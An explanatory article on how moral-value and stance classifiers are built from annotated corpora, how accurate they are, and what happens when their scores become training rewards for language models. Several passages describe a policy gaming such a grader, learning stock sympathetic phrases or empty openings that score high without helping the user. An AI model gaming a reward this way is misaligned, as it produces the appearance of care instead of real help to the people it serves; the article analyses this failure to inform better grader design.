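# Value Classifiers as Training Rewards: How Their Errors Shape the Models They Grade

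## What value classifiers are and how a score becomes a reward

A value classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to express a specific moral or political value, such as care, loyalty or support for a carbon tax. Social scientists use these classifiers to study more news, speeches and social media posts than any team of human readers could get through. Because the score is a number and takes little effort to produce, developers can also use it as a reward when training a language model, which then learns to produce text that scores higher.

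Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother has moved in after a fall and that she hasn't slept properly for a month. The chatbot's language model drafts two replies. One says that this is a lot to carry, that her mother is lucky to have her, and that her brother might take the weekends. The other gives the phone number and opening hours of the local respite service. A classifier for care might score the warm reply 0.91 and the practical one 0.22 (these figures are invented but plausible). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the warm one more likely, for this prompt and similar ones. The scores don't show whether the warm reply helped the mother, or improved her daughter's sleep, more than the phone number would have.

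The classifier here is a *grader*, a model whose score is used as a reward in training. The model being trained is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a probability distribution over possible outputs.

### Foundations, values and stances

Care is one of five categories in Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed from 2004 onwards to explain why moral codes differ so much between societies but still share themes. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham and colleagues (2013) argue that evolution gives the human mind a first draft of morality, suited to a few recurring social problems, and that each culture then revises it. They pair each foundation with a vice and trace the foundation to an old problem, though what triggers it today can be very different from that problem.

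| Foundation | Vice | Underlying problem | Present-day triggers | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Kindness |
| Fairness | Cheating | Gaining from two-way exchange | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Holding a coalition together | Sports teams, nations | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
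| Authority | Subversion | Getting on within a hierarchy | Bosses, respected professionals | Obedience, deference |
| Sanctity | Degradation | Avoiding disease | Immigration, sexual conduct that people regard as deviant | Temperance, piety, cleanliness |

The theory is descriptive, so a high score for authority does not mean that a text is good. Graham and colleagues point out that social conservatives in the United States consider obedience a virtue, while for social liberals it can be neutral or a vice. The list of foundations is also unsettled. In 2023 a team led by Mohammad Atari split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit). A classifier with a single "fairness" output therefore combines two ideas that often conflict in arguments about tax or university admissions.

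*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. Shalom Schwartz's original theory arranges ten of these values in a circle. The first six are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) and security (safety and stability). Tradition (keeping cultural and religious customs) and conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms) share the next segment. Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) comes next, followed by universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature), which borders self-direction.

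Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, and distant ones tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Among the broader groups of values, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. The theory allows this because it treats the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the choice of boundaries is partly a matter of convenience. Even a perfectly engineered classifier would therefore confuse some neighbours, such as tradition and conformity. Rewarding one value may well affect how strongly a model expresses others, but the circle describes human motives, and whether a trained model's text follows it is an empirical question.

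*Stance* is the position a text takes for, against or neutral towards a stated target, such as a person, policy or proposition. It differs from sentiment, which is the general tone of the text. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) labelled the same tweets for both and found that knowing the sentiment helps a system detect stance but is not enough on its own. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in sentiment but supports the policy. The usual labels are favour, against and neither, and some schemes add a fourth for text that only asks about the target.

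A text can also express a stance indirectly. *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017) describes the rules of the SemEval-2016 competition, under which a tweet favours a target if it attacks the target's opponent or echoes somebody else's support for the target. The label concerns what a reader can infer about the tweeter. A language model's reply has no tweeter, so a stance grader used in training can only score the position the text expresses.

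### Word lists, encoders and prompted models

Detectors come in three main kinds. The simplest is a word list. A program looks up each word of a text and adds one to a foundation's count for every match, so "deceive" might add one to loyalty. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the three lists that researchers use most for moral foundations, which run from nearly 600 words to about 3,200. The lists overlap little. The two compiled by experts share 281 words, under half of the shorter one. Longer texts get more matches, and for the largest list the correlation between length and matches is 0.98. One 140-word post was classed as concerned with authority because it contained "refuse" once. In one of the lists, "mother" counts towards care and "father" towards authority, regardless of what the text says about them.

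Fine-tuned encoders take context into account. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The best-known encoder, BERT, processes the words to the left and right of each position together, and its smaller version has 110 million parameters (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*). To make a value classifier, researchers take an encoder already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on examples that people have labelled, until it outputs a probability for each value.

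The meaning of the probability depends on the classifier's design. Nguyen and colleagues built one such classifier, Mformer, to score only whether a foundation is relevant to a text. They merged the labels for virtue and vice, so a post that gloats over a beating can score high for care. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), Borenstein, Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers for the ten Schwartz values. Each takes the name of a value and a text as input. The first estimates *presence*, the probability that the value is at issue in the text. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the second estimates *polarity*, whether the text is for or against the value.

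A prompted language model needs no special training. The developer writes an instruction that defines the value or names the target, adds the text, and asks a general-purpose model for a label or a number. Researchers call this zero-shot detection if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Language models have changed every stage of stance detection, according to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), and they are especially useful for new topics that have no labelled data yet. But the wording of the prompt now defines the value, so a developer who rewords the prompt has built a different classifier, possibly without noticing.

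### Four readings of a score

A score of 0.91 for care can mean that the text *mentions* the value, as in "Whether daughters owe their mothers care is an old question in ethics", which takes no side. It can mean that the text *upholds* the value, as in "It was kind of you to take her in", which approves of an act by the standard of care. The text may *argue for* the value by giving reasons why care for parents should outweigh a career. Or it may *recommend conduct that serves* the value, as in "Put a rail by the bath and ask the doctor to review her blood pressure tablets." This last example contains almost no moral language, though it would probably help the mother most of the four.

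Existing detectors cover these readings unevenly. Word lists and Mformer detect mentions of a value, which don't necessarily indicate approval. In the Reddit results of Borenstein and colleagues, the communities with the highest presence scores for tradition include both r/AskAPriest and r/atheism. A polarity classifier addresses whether a text upholds a value, and a stance detector with the value itself as its target comes close to detecting whether the text argues for it. Recommended conduct is harder to score because a grader would have to judge what happens if somebody follows the advice. That takes factual knowledge, such as knowledge of baths and blood pressure, which no moral vocabulary contains. A developer can prompt a language model to make this judgement, but the model's factual mistakes then affect the value score too.

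The readings also disagree in the opposite case, when a reply uses tender language about the mother throughout but advises the daughter to stop the tablets.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose people have checked 1,000 replies and found that 200 uphold care. A classifier scores the same replies, and its users count any score above 0.5 as a yes. The counts below are invented.

| | Classifier: yes | Classifier: no | Total |
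|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds care | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Does not uphold care | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The 100 replies in the lower left are *false positives*, which the classifier credited with a value they don't have, and the 50 in the upper right are *false negatives*, where it missed a value that was present. *Precision* is the share of yes answers that are right, 150 out of 250, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, 150 out of 200, or 0.75. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Accuracy is higher, at 85%, but a classifier that always answered no would reach 80%.

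Precision depends on how common the value is. If only 50 of the 1,000 replies upheld care and the classifier erred at the same rates as before, its precision would drop to about 0.24. Precision measured on one collection of text therefore does not apply to another where the value is more or less common, and training deliberately changes how common the value is.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a classifier's stated probability and the observed frequency of the label. Among replies that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 0.8, about 80% have the value. If the 250 yes answers in the table had an average score of 0.85, the classifier would be overconfident there, because only 60% of them are correct. Calibration matters more for training than F1 does, because F1 requires a cut-off, while the policy often receives the raw score as its reward. A reply scored 0.95 then gets a higher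 reward than one scored 0.85, even though both count as a yes.

### The training loop

Developers built the standard method around reward models, which they train on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that any other classification model can replace the reward model, and a value classifier works without modification.

1. The developer's program draws a prompt from a fixed dataset.
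2. The policy samples one or more complete replies to it.
3. The grader gives each whole reply a single number.
4. The program compares each number with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually scores on that prompt. The difference is the reply's *advantage*.
5. An update shifts the policy's parameters so that replies with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely. The changed policy then samples fresh replies, and the round begins again.

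The score doesn't show which part of a reply produced it. If a high-scoring reply gives sound advice and also says "your poor mother" three times, the update makes both habits more likely.

Left to itself, the loop would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that achieves

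$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the dataset *D*, *y* is a reply sampled from the policy, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the grader's score. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before this training. Training maximises the average score minus β times the policy's distance from π_ref. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own replies of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*). It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows fastest when the policy favours replies that π_ref almost never produces. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from π_ref to raise its score.

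A reply that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start of training contributes a log ratio of about 2.3. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.12. If a stock phrase raises the care score by 0.3 without adding any care, using it still increases the net reward. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it applies equally to real improvements and tricks. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, while many setups that train models to reason on checkable problems had switched it off.

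Two algorithms for updating the policy are common in this literature. One, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the reward. It then raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) according to how far the actual reward was above or below the prediction. PPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction, which limits how much a single batch of replies can change the policy.

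GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops PPO's forecasting network and instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the reply gets that same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on step size.

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can amplify a grader's noise. Four replies with care scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 have advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Four replies with scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 have the same advantages. Differences of a hundredth, which are surely noise for most value classifiers, therefore change the policy as much as differences that any reader would notice. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division.

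### Measuring a corpus and rewarding a policy

Borenstein and colleagues applied their classifiers to posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit communities, at most 1,000 from each, and averaged the scores by community. People wrote those posts between January and August 2022, without trying to score well on a classifier. A good deal of error is tolerable in such a study. If each post's score is off by 0.3 in a random direction, the average of 1,000 posts is off by only about 0.01. Systematic error, which follows some feature of the text, does not average out, but the analyst can label a sample by hand, estimate the error and correct for it. The correction stays valid because the posts don't change.

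A policy changes in response to the classifier. Suppose the 100 false positives in the table of 1,000 replies share a habit, such as a sympathetic opening line followed by nothing useful. Their number would stay the same in a fixed corpus, but in training they earn the same reward as the 150 replies that do uphold care, so the update makes the habit more common in the next batch. The hand-labelled sample from before training then no longer describes what the policy writes. If the empty opening is also easier to produce than real help, it can come to dominate the policy's replies.

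Even random grading errors do not average out in training, because the loop favours the replies that score highest, and those are disproportionately ones the grader has overrated. A grader should therefore be judged by its accuracy on high-scoring replies rather than its average accuracy on ordinary text. The policy drifts towards those replies during training, and they may resemble nothing in the test set. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, over-optimization, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones, whereas an over-optimized policy scores better even on new prompts, while the quality the score was meant to measure peaks and then declines.

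A correction that works for analysing a corpus can create a new flaw when the score becomes a reward. For word lists, Nguyen and colleagues found that dividing the number of matches by the length of the text removes the advantage of long documents, and they consider this the better choice for anyone who has to use such lists. Used as a reward, however, the corrected score favours short replies dense with listed words, so a reply consisting only of the word "mother" would get the highest possible score for care.

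## How value labels are made and where noise enters

A fine-tuned classifier learns what counts as care from texts that people have labelled. If those people answered a narrow question or disagreed about hard cases, the classifier's scores reflect this and later affect the model trained on them. The first errors in a value reward therefore arise when people label the texts, for instance by reading a tweet and ticking boxes.

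### Three corpora

Joe Hoover and colleagues released the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus in 2020. Its tweets cover seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) report in *Learning Moral Diversity* that the labelling was unevenly divided among annotators. The average annotator labelled about a seventh of the tweets, a few labelled most of them, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common.

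For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected comments from 12 Reddit communities on US politics, French politics and everyday life. They trained 27 undergraduates as annotators for two months, then kept five, partly for their commitment and partly for how well they agreed with the others. Selecting for agreement must have raised the agreement figures somewhat. Trager and colleagues also told the annotators not to suppress their own beliefs for the sake of agreement.

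*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig et al., 2026) presents the main corpus for Schwartz values, which the ValueEval'24 competition used. The corpus contains 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. The annotators followed the guidelines in *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock et al., 2024). They highlighted the shortest stretch of a sentence that expresses a value, chose one or more of the 19 values, and recorded whether the text presents the value as (partly) attained or (partly) constrained.

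| | Twitter corpus | Reddit corpus | ValuesML / ValueEval'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 35,108 tweets | 16,123 comments | 74,231 sentences |
| Annotators | 23, trained | 5 trained undergraduates | Trained annotators, with expert curation |
| Question | Which virtues and vices of five foundations does the tweet express, if any? | Which of six foundations are present, if any? | Which of 19 values does the sentence express, and are they attained or constrained? |
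| Labels per text | 3 to 8, mostly 3 or 4 | 3 to 5, mostly 3 or 4 | One final set |
| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha low to moderate, lowest for authority, loyalty and purity | Fleiss' kappa mostly low, but medium to high after an adjustment for rare labels | Users cannot compute it from the final labels |

Both moral foundations corpora call sanctity "purity". The Reddit corpus has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. It also has a label for "thin" morality, which covers judgements such as "John is a good man" that don't indicate a particular foundation.

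Moral talk is rare on Reddit, so Trager and colleagues drew half of their corpus from the 5% of comments whose words were closest to a list of seed words for the moral foundations. This gives a classifier many training examples with open moral vocabulary, but probably too few that show care without it, such as advice about a bath rail.

Annotators also have to guess what a writer meant. One example in the Reddit coding manual is the comment "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." This is probably about equality if a civil rights campaigner wrote it and about purity if a conservative Christian did, but the annotator doesn't know who wrote it. The annotators also read each comment without the post it replied to, mainly because the posts are long. In r/AmItheAsshole, this meant they read strangers' verdicts on who was in the wrong in a quarrel without reading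 the poster's description of it. Annotators are told to record low confidence in such cases, but a classifier trained only on yes-or-no labels isn't given that rating.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that most English-language work on the Schwartz corpus uses a machine-translated version, in which only about 14% of sentences were originally English. For the rest, the labels were made for the original text, but the classifier learns from a translation. Some values are also very rare. Humility appears in 0.24% of sentences, compared with 8.6% for societal security, the most common value, so a few odd judgements can change what a classifier learns about humility.

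### Violations that count as positives

The guidelines for the Schwartz corpus treat a call to act for a value as attaining it. They give "We need to do more to protect the environment" as an example of *universalism: nature*, attained, though a reader might have expected "constrained" because the sentence implies that the environment lacks protection. An invented example of the same value, constrained, would be "The dam will finish off the river's last salmon."

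Many researchers discard this distinction before training. Yeste and Rosso follow earlier work in giving sentence *s* a positive label for value *v* whenever either box has a tick:

$$y_{s,v} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \text{attained}_{s,v} + \text{constrained}_{s,v} > 0$$

The dam sentence, the call to protect the environment, and a sentence that celebrates the end of the salmon then all have identical labels. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) merges the labels in the same way, which is sensible for studying which values appear together, since it doesn't matter there whether a sentence supports a value. It matters a great deal for a reward, because a policy trained on the merged label could get as much reward for describing the destruction of nature as for defending it.

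Touché's competition page, *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), lists one sub-task for detecting which values a sentence refers to and another for deciding whether it attains or constrains them. A developer training a classifier can therefore recover the distinction between attaining and constraining a value from the original labels, but one who downloads a classifier already trained on merged labels can't.

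The moral foundations data have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons for merging virtue and vice in Mformer: cultures differ over what counts as a virtue or a vice, no theory supports treating the distinction as one between positive and negative sentiment, and judging polarity adds more noise to labels that are already noisy. Some datasets also lack polarity labels. Merging is reasonable for measuring which moral concerns people raise, but the merged labels can include threats. One example of care in the Reddit coding manual is a tweet that threatens Hurricane Sandy with violence if it hurts anybody the writer loves.

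### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who almost never mark a value will agree on most texts, however badly they understand it. Suppose each of them marks 50 texts out of 1,000 for sanctity, and they agree on 930:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| First annotator: no | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

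Agreement of 93% sounds excellent. But if both had ticked 5% of the boxes at random, they would have agreed on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of the texts. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators actually used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.93 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.26$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and allows for missing labels, which suits the Twitter corpus because no annotator labelled all of it.

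*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) contains a more extreme case from real data. Three annotators judged whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to the situation listed with it. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073. When they judged whether the valence label was correct, raw agreement was lower, at 86.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.345. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement on relevance and about 79% on valence. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators had to pick one of ten Schwartz values for each Russian text. Pairs agreed on only 62.4% of texts, but kappa was 0.582 because two people choosing among ten options rarely agree by chance.

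Trager and colleagues consider ordinary kappa too harsh when a label is rare, and also report an adjusted version, PABAK. For a yes-or-no label and two annotators, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one. In the sanctity example it is 0.86, so the same judgements have a poor kappa and a very good PABAK. This explains how agreement in the Reddit corpus can be both "low" and "medium to high".

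The low figure is the more useful warning for somebody building a reward. PABAK is high mainly because annotators agree that many texts have nothing to do with sanctity. The positive labels matter most in training, and in the example the second annotator confirmed only 15 of the first annotator's 50.

### One label from several marks

Most classifiers need a single answer for each text, so researchers have to combine several annotators' marks into one label. Trager and colleagues use a majority vote, which they define as at least half of the annotators. About two in five of the Reddit comments in their dataset have four annotators, and for those comments a two-two tie counts as a yes.

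Nguyen and colleagues used a looser rule for Mformer, counting a text as positive for a foundation if even one annotator marked it. The table compares the two rules on the Reddit corpus. The majority shares are the counts from Trager and colleagues divided by 17,886, the number of comments Nguyen and colleagues found in the released file.

| Foundation | Positive by majority | Positive by a single mark | Ratio |
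|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 11.4% | 26.5% | 2.3 |
| Authority | 5.9% | 19.2% | 3.3 |
| Loyalty | 3.3% | 11.1% | 3.3 |
| Sanctity | 1.8% | 9.8% | 5.4 |

A majority vote would thus have labeled as negative more than four-fifths of the Reddit comments used as positive examples of sanctity in Mformer's training. The Twitter data are similar. Ren and colleagues count 11,982 individual marks for purity, and the single-mark rule labels roughly 7,800 tweets as positive. Each positive tweet therefore has about 1.5 marks from an average of 3.7 annotators, which means that at least close to half of these tweets are labeled positive because of one person's mark.

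Nguyen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that annotators rely on moral intuition and are more likely to miss a foundation than to invent one. They add that a majority vote would leave much less training data, and they accept more noise to keep that data. The first argument is plausible, since it is easier to overlook one of five foundations in a comment than to see one that has no basis in the text.

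Even if annotators are more likely to miss a value than to mark one that isn't there, their positive labels can still be wrong. Suppose 50 texts out of 1,000 express sanctity. Three annotators judge each text independently, and each misses 40% of the real cases and wrongly marks 2% of the others, so the miss rate is twenty times the false-positive rate. The results would be as follows.

| Rule | Real cases found (of 50) | False positives (of 950) | Share of positives that are right |
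|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 47 | 56 | 46% |
| At least two marks | 32 | 1 | 97% |

The single-mark rule finds nearly every real case, but more than half of its positives are wrong because there are 19 texts without the value for every text with it. Real annotators do not err independently, so the true figures will differ, but the value's rarity will still raise the share of positives that are wrong.

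The rule also changes what a well-calibrated score means. A classifier trained on single-mark labels estimates the chance that at least one of three or four people would see the value in a text. If three annotators are equally likely to mark a text, a score of 0.9 means each has about a 54% chance of marking it. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the same score means each has about an 80% chance. A policy rewarded by the first classifier can therefore earn close to the maximum reward with text in which nearly half of readers would not see the value.

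The single-mark rule may still suit a study of a fixed corpus, where missed cases are a problem and an analyst can correct for false positives. In training, false positives that follow a feature of the text are more dangerous than annotators' random slips. Random slips contain no pattern for a classifier to learn, and they mostly raise its scores on all texts. If one annotator habitually marks angry tweets about the police as sanctity, the single-mark rule turns those marks into labels even if no other annotator agrees, whereas a majority vote usually blocks them.

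Another option is to give more weight to reliable annotators. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) describes the data for an earlier competition, in which three crowdworkers answered 54 yes-or-no questions about each of 4,780 new arguments. The researchers combined the answers with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights their answers accordingly. They then checked 727 arguments by hand, because conclusions that explicitly mentioned a value had confused some crowdworkers. MACE can't correct a misunderstanding that most workers share, and it may treat a thoughtful person with unusual views as unreliable.

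### Auditing the labels

Researchers can also try to find and remove bad labels instead of choosing a better voting rule. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways to do this on the Twitter and Reddit corpora and on a corpus of news articles. For the news corpus, 557 people each received 15 articles, were assigned one foundation per article, and highlighted every passage they thought reflected that foundation.

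Their first audit looks for texts that divide the annotators. For each text it computes the entropy of the marks,

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

where *P*ⱼ is the share of all marks on the text that went to label *j*. Entropy is zero if every mark has the same label, and it rises as the marks spread out. One tweet in the Twitter corpus reports that the police beat Freddie Gray, who was unarmed, and that he died. It received two marks each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is about 1.75, where the maximum for 11 labels is 2.40, so the audit would remove it early.

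High entropy can mean that annotators were confused about a tweet or that the tweet expresses several values. If every annotator marked a tweet for both harm and cheating, they would agree perfectly, yet the entropy would be 0.69. Mokhberian and colleagues themselves describe the Freddie Gray tweet as containing several moral dimensions.

The second audit checks each annotator's judgement separately, using the *silhouette coefficient*. An encoder places all texts in a space where similar texts lie close together. The average distance from the text to other texts with the same label is *a*, and the average distance to texts with the nearest other label is *b*. The coefficient is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. If a tweet marked as degradation is on average 0.8 from other degradation tweets but 0.6 from those marked as authority, its coefficient is −0.25, which suggests a mistake.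 The audit removes that judgement and keeps any others on the same tweet.

To test the audits, Mokhberian and colleagues removed increasing fractions of each corpus and trained an encoder to predict the label most annotators chose, with ties broken at random. For comparison, they removed the same amount of data at random. Removing judgements with low silhouette coefficients improved accuracy and F1 on all three corpora, while random removal never helped. Removing high-entropy texts clearly helped on Twitter and helped a little on Reddit. It did not help on news, because many passages there have a single highlight, so their entropy is zero even if the highlight is an error, and because annotators who were looking for different foundations can appear to disagree when they were not asked the same question.

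The gains are real but hard to apply to a grader. Mokhberian and colleagues filtered each corpus before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test set was filtered too, and part of the improvement may reflect an easier test. The comparison with random removal can't rule this out, because random removal leaves the hard cases in. A policy's replies go through no such filter before the grader scores them.

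The silhouette audit may also remove correct labels, because it flags texts that look unlike others with the same label. Practical advice about a bath rail looks little like a typical care tweet, so if one perceptive annotator labelled it as care, the audit would probably remove that label. A grader trained on the remaining labels would recognise a narrower range of texts as care, closer to the stock phrases that a policy can easily produce. Mokhberian and colleagues raise a related worry, that filtering could remove more judgements from some groups of people than from others, and they suggest balancing the removals between groups.

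### Modelling each annotator

Ren and colleagues reject the assumption behind these audits, arguing that much of the disagreement between annotators is moral diversity and that a classifier loses part of what it should measure when it averages that disagreement away. They therefore train a model to predict whether each of the 23 Twitter annotators would label a tweet as virtue, vice or absent.

The model starts with BERT, which processes the tweet the same way for every annotator, and adds a layer specific to each annotator. The simpler version of this layer has three numbers per annotator, one for each answer, which raise or lower the annotator's chance of choosing that answer. The larger version has separate weights for each annotator over 256 features of the text, so two annotators can respond differently to the same content. Ren and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary BERT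 classifier that ignores who is labelling, and scored them with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers.

| Foundation | Ordinary BERT | Points added by three numbers per annotator | Further points added by full weights | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
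| Fairness | 69.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

The gain of about ten points shows that much of the disagreement is predictable rather than random. Some of it may not come from moral differences, though, because some people tick boxes more readily than others. The three-number version can capture little beyond this tendency, and Ren and colleagues found that it did about as well when they replaced its learned numbers with each annotator's label frequencies. Roughly four of the ten points may therefore reflect strictness rather than values.

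The other six points are better evidence for their view because they come from differences in how annotators respond to content. The gains are largest for authority and purity. Americans of different politics are known to differ on these foundations, so the pattern fits the idea of moral diversity. But these labels are also rarer and have lower agreement, so vague definitions could produce the same pattern. Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so they could not check whether the learned differences match anything about the people.

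Evidence from Reddit is weaker. Trager and colleagues gave language models 10 to 30 examples of one annotator's labels and asked them to label new comments as that person would. They report modest gains, mostly for annotators who often disagreed with the majority, and call the overall comparison inconclusive because the best approach depended on the measure. A prompt with 30 examples is a much weaker method than a trained layer, so these findings neither confirm nor contradict the Twitter result.

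Both explanations apply to some labels. Mokhberian and colleagues give the example of a tweet, "no justice, no peace", that was labelled both degradation and "non-moral", and they consider both labels wrong. Trager and colleagues moved a similar tweet with that slogan from "non-moral" to proportionality when they wrote their coding manual. These labels were most likely errors. But the label for a tweet that welcomes the arrest of six police officers may well depend on what the annotator thinks of the police. Asking the same people to label the same texts again a few weeks later would help separate the two explanations. An annotator who contradicts their own earlier answer has made a slip, while two annotators who consistently disagree either judge the text differently or read the instructions differently. Neither study had such repeated labels.

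A developer who treats disagreement as noise will clean the labels, train one classifier and use its score as the reward. If Ren and colleagues are right, that score depends on an unstated decision about whose judgement counts. Suppose a reply tells the exhausted daughter that family comes before her job, and the model predicts that three annotators would see loyalty in it with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. A milder reply gets 0.60 for all three. Averaging the probabilities gives the first reply the higher reward, 0.65 to 0.60. Using the lowest probability gives the second reply the higher reward, 0.60 to 0.10. Better labels would not settle which method is right, because the developer still has to choose between a reply in which most annotators are very likely to see loyalty and one in which every annotator is more likely than not to see it.

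Existing models of annotators aren't ready for this use. Ren and colleagues tried to get a single answer for each tweet by running all 23 annotators' layers on it and averaging the predictions. The larger version of their model was best at predicting individuals, but it did substantially worse than ordinary BERT at predicting the aggregated label. They attribute this to gaps in the corpus, since the method has to predict annotators' opinions on topics they never labelled. The problem would be worse when grading a policy in training, because none of the 23 annotators ever labelled a chatbot's reply.

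## How accurate value classifiers are on new text

Researchers test a value classifier by comparing its answers with human labels on texts it did not see in training. The score therefore measures agreement with noisy labels, and it applies only to the kind of text in the test set. Besides F1, studies of moral foundations report the *AUC*, the probability that the classifier scores a random text with the value above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't require a cut-off or depend on how common the value is.

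### Moral foundations

Before 2025 the main trained detectors were Mformer and MoralBERT. Mformer has a separate encoder for each moral foundation. Nguyen and colleagues reported that its AUC was 4 to 12% higher than that of earlier methods on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and up to 17% higher on four other datasets. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, trained a separate model for each virtue and vice. MoralBERT's average F1 was 11 to 32% higher than that of word lists, older word embeddings and zero-shot GPT-4 on text from the same platforms as its training data. The Reddit corpus has no labels for whether a comment upholds or violates a foundation, so the MoralBERT team assigned them with an automatic sentiment scorer, and the model partly learned tone from those comments.

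In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compared the two with their own detector, CHARM, and with MoVa, a 2025 method that prompts the general-purpose model GPT-4o mini. Each cell gives AUC, then F1.

| Test text | Mformer | MoralBERT | MoVa | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.72 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
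| News sentences | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.83 / 0.55 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.54 |
| Rules of thumb for everyday life | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.46 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot dialogue | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.50 |
| Short scenarios of moral violations | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.67 |
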